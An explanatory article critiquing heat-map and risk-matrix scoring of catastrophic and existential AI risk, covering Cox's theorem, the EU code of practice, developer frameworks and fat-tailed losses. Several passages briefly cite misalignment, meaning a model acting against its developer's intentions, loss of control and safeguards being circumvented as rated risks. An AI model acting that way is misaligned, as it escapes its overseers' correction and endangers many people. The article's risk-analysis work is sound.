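# Critiques of likelihood-times-impact risk scoring for catastrophic and existential AI risk

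## What is likelihood-times-impact scoring, and where is it used for catastrophic AI risk?

In likelihood-times-impact scoring, an assessor rates how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, then combines the two ratings into a risk score, usually by multiplying them. Organisations usually display their scores on a heat map, or risk matrix, which is a grid with likelihood bands on one axis, impact bands on the other, and cells coloured by priority. Financial regulators, colleges and emergency planners all use such grids.

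AI developers and the European Union now apply versions of the method to catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI contributes to harm on the scale of a million deaths or more (authors and companies set different thresholds). The most severe form is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. People disagree about whether an everyday management tool can handle harms that large. The risk analyst Tony Cox argued in 2008 that heat maps can misrank even ordinary risks. The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb has attacked attempts to estimate rare, enormous losses from limited records, and philosophers such as Toby Ord have asked how much weight to give a small chance of extinction.

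### Enterprise risk management

The method is usually used in enterprise risk management (ERM), the practice of identifying, rating and treating all of an organisation's risks in one system. Under ERM, the risks of a fire, a fraud and a failed product launch go into the same register, whereas otherwise the safety officer and the finance department might keep separate lists. Two documents shape most of the field: ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, and the ERM framework of COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing bodies.

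ISO (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and notes that people usually express it through sources, potential events, consequences and likelihood. *Risk management — Guidelines* (ISO, 2018) sets out a process that runs from scope and criteria through identification, analysis and evaluation to treatment, followed by monitoring and reporting. The steps do not include a scoring method. The document is guidance for organisations of any size or sector, and companies cannot be certified against it. A companion standard on techniques, IEC 31010, describes the risk matrix as one option among many.

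COSO is about as open. Under its principles, an organisation assesses the severity of each risk, prioritises risks, chooses responses and forms a view of the whole portfolio. Baylor University's summary of the framework for its staff adds that priority depends on severity "in the context of risk appetite", the amount of risk an organisation is willing to carry. Martin's list of the contents of COSO's 2016 draft includes heat maps as a topic under the assessment of severity, but the principle itself is only that the organisation assesses severity.

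In practice, companies use a narrower range of methods than the standards allow. COSO's *From Guidance to Action* (2026) opens with a fictional director whose packet for a risk committee call contains "the familiar trio" of a heat map, a list of 25 top risks and a paragraph on risk appetite. Heat maps are customary in the profession, but a company could drop them without giving up enterprise risk management.

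### How to build a heat map

The first factor to rate is likelihood. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), the public risk grid of an English county's emergency planners, has five likelihood bands, rated 1 to 5: under 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and over 25%. A band also needs a period, since a 1% chance per year differs from a 1% chance per decade, and scales in use can be imprecise about this. Fleming College's *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating*, a Canadian college's scoring sheet, defines a "rare" event both as one that may occur within 25 years and as one with an "immediate chance" under 1%. Once in 25 years is about 4% a year, so the two definitions are consistent only if "immediate" means a few months at most.

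Impact also needs five bands. The bands here are numbers of deaths, chosen for illustration: fewer than 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and more than 10,000. The Staffordshire percentages are read as yearly chances. Each cell holds the product of its likelihood and impact ratings, and the designer chooses the cut-offs for the colours. In the grid below, scores up to 4 are green, 5 to 9 yellow, 10 to 14 orange, and 15 or more red.

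| Impact (deaths) | 1: under 0.2% | 2: 0.2–1% | 3: 1–5% | 4: 5–25% | 5: over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 10,000 | 5 yellow | 10 orange | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| 4: 1,000–10,000 | 4 green | 8 yellow | 12 orange | 16 red | 20 red |
| 3: 100–1,000 | 3 green | 6 yellow | 9 yellow | 12 orange | 15 red |
| 2: 10–100 | 2 green | 4 green | 6 yellow | 8 yellow | 10 orange |
| 1: under 10 | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 yellow |

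A flood with a 2% yearly chance of killing 300 people gets a 3 for likelihood and a 3 for impact. Multiplying these gives a score of 9, which falls in a yellow cell. The colour determines who deals with the risk and when. A red risk might go to the board this month, while a green one might wait for next year's review.

The product looks like an expected loss, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its loss. It is something else. The ratings form an ordinal scale, one whose numbers give only an order, so that 4 is more than 2 but not necessarily twice as much. Compare two risks on the grid:

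- Risk A has a 10% yearly chance of killing 50 people. It scores 4 × 2 = 8, and its expected loss is 5 deaths a year.
- Risk B has a 0.5% yearly chance of killing 5,000 people. It scores 2 × 4 = 8, and its expected loss is 25 deaths a year.

The scores are equal, but the expected losses differ by a factor of five. If one hazard could produce either outcome, its expected loss would be the sum of the two, 30 deaths a year, but the assessor would still have to choose one cell for it.

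Multiplying ordinal ratings can make the ranking of risks depend on the numbers used to label the bands. A risk rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact scores 5, just below a risk rated 2 and 3, which scores 6. If the five bands are relabeled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order stays the same, but the first risk now scores 16 and the second 8. Expected loss doesn't have this problem, because it is calculated from probabilities and deaths, which the designer of the grid cannot relabel.

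Organisations have decent reasons to put up with this. A committee can rate twenty risks in an afternoon, and it doesn't need data. On Fleming College's sheet, raters can give a risk a 3 if they judge that it "might occur at some time". The method also puts different kinds of risk on one page. Staffordshire's grid has 59 entries, including a dam collapse, rated high impact, and an international terrorist attack "with strategic implications", rated very low impact, presumably because the planners were rating the effect on Staffordshire. Similarly, *Appendix 2* (2025), from Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, sorts the main vulnerabilities of financial institutions by probability and consequence as the basis for a risk matrix. A rough shared picture may well be more useful for dividing a fixed budget among fifty problems than a precise one that nobody has time to produce.

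### Scoring AI risks

Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett made an early proposal to apply these tools to AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews ten techniques from other safety-critical industries and suggests how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) could use each of them. It covers two techniques for the evaluation step, risk matrices and checklists. Koessler and Schuett acknowledged that the ten techniques would be obvious to risk professionals in other industries and would not be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI.

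Two years later the risk matrix appeared in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the code gives them a way to show that they comply. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says the code is voluntary, was prepared by independent experts and was published on 10 July 2025. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Cohere. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and the Commission's list includes neither Meta nor NVIDIA. The Commission planned to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

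The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (Measure 3.4). The estimate may be qualitative or quantitative, and may take the form of a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The chapter's examples are a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry reading "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high", and a numerical entry with a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. These formats carry very different amounts of information. A full probability distribution shows how much of the risk comes from the worst outcomes, while "unlikely" times "high" could describe a costly data breach or a pandemic. However, the chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art"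 estimation methods, so one could argue that a matrix alone is inadequate for some risks.

Signatories decide whether to proceed under a different rule. Measure 4.1 requires them to sort each systemic risk into tiers that they define by model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories may also use risk estimates to define the tiers. They may use other criteria instead only where tiers do not suit the risk, and never for the risks the chapter names, such as chemical and biological weapons or loss of control. They then add a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that someone gets around. The chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and gives no number. If a signatory finds the risks unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars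 it from proceeding until it has dealt with them.

So in Europe a company can use a heat map to describe a catastrophic AI risk in the report it must file with the EU's AI Office, but for the most serious risks it cannot use the map alone to decide whether a model is acceptable. One argument for this limit is that a developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but the yearly probability that somebody then releases one depends on people and events outside any laboratory. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) reached a similar position a month before the code came out. It recommended quantitative estimates wherever modelling is possible, and systematic scenarios for risks whose estimates come with "unacceptably large error bars". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still has a separate heading for estimating severity and likelihood.

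### What developers do

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. Few of these policies use likelihood-times-impact scoring. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, uses critical capability levels as part of its acceptance criteria for most risk areas, much as in Measure 4.1. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* graded five companies on whether they stated the risk they would tolerate as a numerical severity times a numerical probability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each got 0%, and xAI got 50%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and found a median score of 18%. These low marks may show that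 the companies are careless, or that the kind of numbers the nuclear industry uses are hard to obtain for AI.

NVIDIA is the clearest case of a developer that does multiply likelihood by severity. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. Likelihood runs from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of two ratings, for how long the harm lasts and how fast it arrives, each worth 0.5, 1 or 2. Observability is a similar sum, for how hard the hazard is to detect and to predict. They use a common scale because, they argue, engineers learn little from the exact size of any one risk, whereas comparing relative levels across models and types of risk helps with trade-offs.

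The formula does not include the number of people harmed, so a permanent, instantaneous harm gets the maximum severity of 4 whether it kills one person or a billion. A permanent harm that builds up gradually gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, while an intermittent fault with instantaneous onset gets 3. A slow, irreversible loss of human control over AI would therefore rank as less severe than a recurring glitch. In the worked example, Simkin and colleagues give disinformation a score of 49, falling to 5 after controls, but no combination of the listed values multiplies to 49; the closest possible scores are 48 and 64. NVIDIA also uses a separate preliminary screen, which takes the highest of three ratings, for use case, capabilities and autonomy. Any frontier model lands in the top category, which requires approval from an independent committee. The company states that it is not currently developing frontier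 models.

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, rates likelihood and severity in words and does not combine the two ratings. In the first version of its framework, Cohere (2025) gave illustrative ratings for four harms. Discriminatory output in hiring was rated high on both counts, and insecure code medium to high on both. Child sexual abuse material was rated low in likelihood and very high in severity, and malware low in likelihood and "high to very high" in severity. None of these harms approaches a million deaths, which is unsurprising because Cohere concentrates on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring". In the post announcing the framework, Cohere (2025) described this as a focus on risks that are "known, measured, or observable". That filter is sensible for a vendor of workplace software, but it excludes an unprecedented catastrophe before anyone has rated its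 impact.

Anthropic states its overall risk rating in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low". Anthropic's rating for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company raised the rating in August 2026 and, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A single verbal rating doesn't show whether a developer thinks harm has become more probable or is only less sure of the probability.

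Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its verbal risk rating with eight claims, most of which have their own verbal likelihoods, and its outline of the argument contains no risk matrix. One claim is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected is "very unlikely". The four claims supporting it are each rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger rating depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. Outsiders can dispute a particular step in such an argument, which a coloured cell in a matrix does not allow, and METR did so with an earlier report. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded, partly from non-public material provided by the company, that the report did not adequately support that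 rating.

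## Can a heat map rank a rare catastrophe correctly?

A heat map can set priorities well only if its cells are in roughly the right order. Cox (*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, 2008) checked this mathematically, defining a risk's true size as its probability times its loss. He found four faults, and noted that few researchers had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

One fault is poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The other pairs share a rating or sit in cells whose ranges overlap, so the colours don't show which risk is larger. Cox calls it range compression when a matrix puts very different risks in the same cell or band.

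A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example of Cox's that uses a matrix from an American military standard. One source leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating. But an ounce counts as negligible and ten pounds as marginal or worse, so the first leak scores as a medium risk and the second as a high one, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

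Cox also argued that the categories alone are not enough to allocate a safety budget well. The grid in the previous section shows why. For a hazard that would kill 900 people, cutting the yearly probability from 24% to 6% prevents 162 expected deaths a year but leaves the score at 12, because both probabilities fall in the same band. Cutting the probability from 5.1% to 4.9% prevents only 1.8 expected deaths a year but moves the risk from orange to yellow. According to the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from a risk communication group at Cambridge, participants in experiments favoured moving a risk from one colour to another, and the most numerate were the most likely to do so.

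The last fault is ambiguous inputs. Assessors can't rate severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and two assessors may give the same risks opposite ratings. Wall (2011) adds in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that people tend to treat probabilities between zero and about 5% as zero. An expert who does this could give a 3% chance of extinction the same likelihood rating as a one-in-a-million chance.

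### Cox's theorem

Having found these faults, Cox asked what a designer could salvage. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post from 2009, explains the answer for non-mathematicians. Both axes run from 0 to 1, with impact along the bottom and probability up the side. Cox proposed three conditions for a sensible colouring:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
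- **Betweenness:** a line that rises from a green cell to a red one, with probability and impact both increasing, must cross a cell of some other colour on the way. A small change in the inputs then cannot turn a green risk red.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour. Rectangular cells cannot achieve this exactly, so Cox required it only at the extremes. A cell is red if its risks are as large as those in other red cells and none is as small as a risk in a green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image, and the remaining cells get an intermediate colour.

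Weak consistency by itself implies that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell lies immediately to the left of a red one. The points where probability times impact equals some number n form a curve, probability = n / impact, which falls from left to right. If n is chosen so that the curve crosses the middle of the shared edge, the curve passes through both cells. Green points just above the curve have a risk greater than n, while red points just below it have a risk smaller than n. Some green risks are therefore larger than some red ones, which contradicts weak consistency. The same argument applies when one cell sits on top of the other.

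For example, the shared edge could be at an impact of 0.5, with both cells covering probabilities from 0.5 to 1. A green risk with impact 0.49 and probability 0.9 would then have a size of 0.44, while a red risk with impact 0.51 and probability 0.6 would have a size of only 0.31.

Red cannot appear in the bottom row either. Probabilities in that row go down to zero, so every cell in it, even the one for the worst impact, contains risks close to zero, and some of these are smaller than risks in the green cell at the bottom left. Red cannot appear in the left column for the same reason, since impacts there go down to zero.

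The full theorem uses all three conditions. Under them, the whole bottom row and left column must be green, and the second row and second column cannot contain red. A three-colour 3×3 grid then has only one permissible colouring, with red in the top right cell alone. A 4×4 grid also has only one, with red in the four cells at the top right.

A matrix that meets the conditions must therefore colour its lowest likelihood row green, however severe the harm. On a 4×4 grid with equal bands, that row covers every probability up to 25%, so a 20% chance of human extinction would be green. The left column, which holds the lowest impacts, must also be green. If an impact of 1 stands for the deaths of all 8 billion people, that column covers up to 2 billion deaths, so the certain death of a billion people would be green. Many designers don't meet the conditions. A review of oil-industry papers, summarised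 in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, found that most coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells holding smaller risks than some yellow ones.

Ranking risks by multiplied scores instead of colours can still put a catastrophe below a much smaller harm. Suppose likelihood is scored from 1 to 5 in bands of 20 percentage points, and severity is scored 3 for 1 to 99 deaths and 5 for more than a million. An AI system with a 90% chance of causing fifty deaths through bad medical advice scores 15 (5 × 3). Another with a 0.5% chance of helping somebody start a pandemic that kills more than a million people scores only 5 (1 × 5), although its expected death toll is over 5,000, compared with 45 for the first.

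| Harm | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths, 90% likely | 5 × 3 = 15 | 45 |
| At least a million deaths, 0.5% likely | 1 × 5 = 5 | at least 5,000 |

The pandemic gets a third of the score, although its expected loss is at least a hundred times larger. If it killed all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 40 million deaths and the score would still be 5. Finer likelihood bands help a little. Staffordshire's emergency planners use bands that rate a 0.5% chance as 2, which raises the pandemic's score to 10, still below 15.

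### Worse than random

Risk matrices do worst when probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that more harmful events are rarer. In a 2×2 grid with both axes split at 0.5, a risk is low if both values are under 0.5, high if both are at least 0.5, and medium otherwise. Suppose that probability = 0.75 − severity for every risk.

The two values add up to 0.75, so a medium risk, which has one value of at least 0.5, has another of at most 0.25. Their product is at most 0.125, and it shrinks towards zero as the larger value approaches 0.75. A low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its product is always above 0.125, peaking at about 0.141 when both values are 0.375. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low risk. A manager who treated medium risks before low ones would be wrong every time, while tossing a coin to choose between them would be right half the time.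 Any total between 0.5 and 1 gives the same result.

Real risks don't follow such a neat pattern, but Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect negative correlation between frequency and severity to be common, because risk managers work hardest at making the most harmful events rare. They tested Cox's concern that such correlation can make a matrix rank risks in the wrong order, using twelve infections that blood transfusions could transmit in Canada. The frequencies came from 1987 to 1996, and the severities were assigned by judgement. The correlation was −0.81, yet every yellow risk was still larger than every green one. Range compression was a bigger problem, because the green risks differed in size by a factor of 1,000. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections generated from a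 curve fitted to the real data. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but of limited practical scope, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

That is reassuring for blood banks, which have records of how often each infection turns up. Worse harms are also thought to be rarer in catastrophic AI risk, but assessors there have no comparable record to check the colours against.

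### Range compression in a survey of AI experts

A large survey shows how much a severity scale can hide. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. For each of 24 risks in their areas of expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments carried on as usual:

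| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Three risks tie at a mean of 3.49, though their probabilities of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%. Their intervals overlap, so the experts may not distinguish between them. The difference is clearer for false information. Its mean is only 0.05 below that of dangerous capabilities (AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm), but its probability of catastrophe is about nine percentage points lower, and the two intervals barely overlap. The means are close because a step from "severe" to "catastrophic"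 adds one point, the same as a step from "negligible" to "minor". A risk with a 51% chance of "substantial" harm and a 49% chance of "severe" harm would also average 3.49, with no chance of catastrophe.

The top level compresses much more. It runs from a million deaths to 8 billion, a factor of 8,000, and also includes a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They contrast their results with forecasting tournaments, which gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for a catastrophe with a threshold of 800 million deaths. The higher threshold may not explain the whole gap, since the forecasts came from different people, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled generalist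 forecasters do. But both catastrophes belong in the top level, and the less likely one can be the larger risk. A 21.5% chance of exactly a million deaths is 215,000 expected deaths, while a 0.35% chance of 800 million is 2.8 million.

A conventional heat map would lose still more information. The experts also considered a scenario in which companies and governments take cost-effective precautions, and put the probability of catastrophe between about 5% and 12% for each of the 24 risks. On a grid with Staffordshire's likelihood bands, applied over five years, every catastrophe would rate 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so all 24 would sit in the same red cell with a score of 20.

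Saeri and colleagues avoided this by asking experts for whole distributions, reasoning that a single category would conceal their uncertainty. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* shows the results online as a "Severity × Likelihood Heatmap", but readers can also look up each risk's distribution across the five levels. If they rank the risks by probability of catastrophe instead of by the mean, competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) drops from a tie for first place to fourth among the five risks above. Readers still can't tell how much of that probability is for a million deaths and how much is for extinction.

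### Logarithmic axes

A designer can avoid Cox's green row by using logarithmic axes, on which each band covers values, say, ten times as large as those in the band below. Cox's proof relied on the bottom row reaching down to zero, which a logarithmic band need not do. In a cell for a 0.1 to 1% chance of 1 billion to 10 billion deaths, every risk has an expected loss of at least a million deaths, so the cell can be red without inconsistency. In a cell for a 10 to 100% chance of 1 to 10 deaths, no risk has an expected loss above ten deaths, so that cell can be green.

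Some grids in use make only half of this change. Staffordshire's lowest likelihood band is "under 0.2%", which includes a chance of one in a trillion, so weak consistency still rules out red in that band. In the previous section's grid, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction falls in a yellow cell, with 8 million expected deaths a year.

Closing the lowest band still leaves considerable range compression. A cell that spans a factor of ten in both likelihood and impact spans a factor of 100 in expected loss. For example, a 0.1 to 1% chance of 1 to 10 million deaths could mean 1,000 to 100,000 expected deaths. That may be tolerable when the risks on a register differ by factors of millions. However, an impact scale running from one death to the whole of humanity needs ten bands that each span a factor of ten, so a designer with only five has to make some of them far wider.

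The usual multiplication is also wrong for logarithmic bands. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the assessor should add the two ratings. If each band spans a factor of ten, a risk rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact covers the same range of expected losses as one rated 2 and 4, or 3 and 3, and all three pairs add up to 6. Multiplying the ratings gives 5, 8 and 9, which ranks the rare catastrophe last even though its range of expected losses is the same.

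People also have trouble reading logarithmic scales. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for linear ones. In two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 2,699 members of the British public to different presentations of hypothetical flood risks. Participants answered 18 questions comparing risks on scales where each level was five times the one below.

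In the first experiment, with 1,426 people, those who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and those who read a short text averaged 7.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew with the values averaged 7.75, slightly but significantly better than those who read the text. The second experiment, with 1,273 people, compared axis labels. Participants who saw the levels labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.39, against 7.61 for those who saw 1 to 5, although both groups had been told that each level was five times the one before. The labels seem to have mattered more than the grid, since people who got the steeper labels in a text with a separate key averaged 10.91. People who saw the best matrix design averaged 11.05, so they still got about seven of the 18 answers wrong. The UK government adopted that design's cell shape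 for the 2020 National Risk Register, according to the Winton Centre.

These participants were mostly new to matrices, and each matrix showed only one or two risks. Participants with previous experience did comparatively well on the standard design, so professionals may make fewer mistakes.

### Matrices as aids to discussion

Many risk managers would say that these criticisms miss the point of a matrix. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, values matrices partly because they keep workshops on track and provoke discussion, which he thinks can be more useful than the rating itself. In a reply to the critics, he accepts most of Cox's findings within their scope, but compares them to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't reflect how people take the drug. On this view, studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs reveals little about results in practice.

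This argument has some merit. Cox analysed randomly selected pairs of hazards, not a real risk register, and colleagues may well learn from each other by arguing over whether a hazard deserves a 2 or a 3. The experiments by Sutherland and colleagues tested what individuals understood from a finished matrix, so they are not evidence against this benefit.

Krisper would drop matrices altogether. Assessors would instead estimate a plausible range for each input and run simulations to find the probability of exceeding each level of loss. This takes far more work than scoring a matrix. When a reader who worked on crewed spaceflight raised a similar objection on the blog Eight to Late, its author agreed that the effort was justifiable there, but thought a "quick and dirty" analysis might suit other projects better. By that standard, a risk to millions of lives presumably justifies the effort too.

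The defence is also weaker than it seems. Talbot himself lists consistent prioritisation and focusing decision-makers on the highest-priority risks among the benefits of a matrix, and both require a correct ranking. If workshop participants start with the red cells and run out of time before they reach the green ones, they will never discuss the catastrophe in the bottom row.

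## What happens to the score when losses are fat-tailed and probabilities are unknown?

Better scoring bands do not help an assessor who has no reliable figures to put in them, and for catastrophic AI risk both the likelihood and the impact are in doubt. Past losses can be a poor guide to the size of the next one, and assessors have to estimate the likelihood by argument because there is no record of such catastrophes to count.

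### Fat-tailed losses

A loss distribution has a fat tail if rare, very large losses make up much or most of the total. The usual mathematical form is a power law. For a kind of disaster that kills at least a million people whenever it happens, a power law gives the chance of a toll above x as:

P(toll > x) = (1 million / x)^α

The tail exponent, α, controls how fast that chance shrinks. If α is 2, a toll ten times as large is a hundred times less likely, but if α is 1, it is only ten times less likely. When α is 1, tolls between 1 and 10 million contribute 2.3 million deaths to the average. Tolls between 10 and 100 million are ten times rarer but ten times larger, so they contribute another 2.3 million, as does every further tenfold step. Without an upper limit on deaths, the average is therefore infinite. If α is below 1, each step contributes more than the one before.

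Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that when losses have no finite mean, the average of past losses never converges, however long the record. This happens when the tail exponent, α, is 1 or less. They were writing about pandemics, for which Cirillo and Taleb had estimated an α below 1 from 72 events that each killed more than 1,000 people. Random selections of 30 of those events gave similar values.

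When α is above 1, an average exists, but past losses can still give a badly wrong estimate of it. Most records are too short to contain the rare events that account for much of the average, so the average calculated from them is usually too low. When α is about 1.13, a sample average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as one from 30 observations of a normal, bell-shaped variable. Taleb and colleagues suggest treating anything with an α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

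Small errors in probability can also become large errors in expected loss, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1 while losses can run into the billions. Suppose two assessors agree on everything except the chance of a billion deaths, which one puts at 0.01% and the other at 0.1%. That gap of less than a tenth of a percentage point changes the expected death toll by 900,000.

A death toll cannot exceed the world's population, so the expected death toll is finite. The table below shows the effect of cutting the distribution off at 8 billion deaths.

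| α | Median toll, with cap | Average toll, with cap | Average toll, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 million | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| 1.1 | 1.9 million | 6.5 million | 11 million |
| 1.0 | 2.0 million | 9.0 million | infinite |
| 0.5 | 3.9 million | 89 million | infinite |

Taleb accepts that such averages are finite. In a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020), he and Cirillo calculate a finite "shadow mean" for losses whose mean is only "apparently" infinite.

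With a cap, assessors can compare expected losses again, but the results still depend heavily on α. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the median toll little more than doubles while the average grows thirtyfold. An assessor using a scale whose top band starts at a million deaths would give every row the same impact rating. The average also depends on how the cap is applied. The table leaves out tolls beyond 8 billion and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Counting those tolls as the death of everyone instead would raise the average from 9 to 10 million at α = 1, and from 89 to 178 million at α = 0.5. A cap on deaths also leaves out the people who would never be born after an extinction.

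Economists had a similar dispute over climate change. Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" (2009) assumes that damage is fat-tailed and that an extra unit of consumption becomes valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. The expected value of passing one guaranteed unit to the future is then infinite, so a cost-benefit analysis would recommend almost any sacrifice today. William Nordhaus replied that the theorem depends on special assumptions about both the tail and people's preferences. It fails if the tail is thin enough or if the value of an extra unit has a limit. Setting a limit makes the expected value finite, but the result can still depend heavily on where the analyst sets it.

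Nobody has measured α for AI harm, because no AI catastrophe has happened, so the argument for a fat tail is by analogy. A pandemic started with AI's help would presumably have much the same range of tolls as other pandemics, and self-copying malware also spreads by multiplication. Taleb and colleagues show how multiplication can turn fairly ordinary variation in growth into a fat tail in harm. If a harm grows to a size of e^r, where total growth r follows an exponential distribution with P(r > s) = e^(−λs), then the chance of a harm larger than x is P(r > ln x) = x^(−λ), which is a power law with α = λ.

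The analogy is weaker for harms that do not spread, such as a faulty diagnostic system in one hospital. Taleb and colleagues limit their case for precaution to multiplicative, systemic risks.

### When the argument behind a probability is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

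P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The total probability is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

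A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake may be in the theory, the model or the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

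Their main test case is particle physics. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, put the yearly chance of creating planet-destroying "strange matter" below two in a billion. The argument had around 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was still tiny, under one in a trillion a year.

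*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Under the formula, the difference between 10^−40 and 10^−20 hardly matters, because the second term would be far larger than either.

Allowing for a possible flaw in the argument raises an estimate of one in a billion, because the estimate has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. This holds even though a flawed argument can, in general, overstate a risk as easily as understate it. The same reasoning would lower an estimate near 100% and would change a moderate one only slightly, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%.

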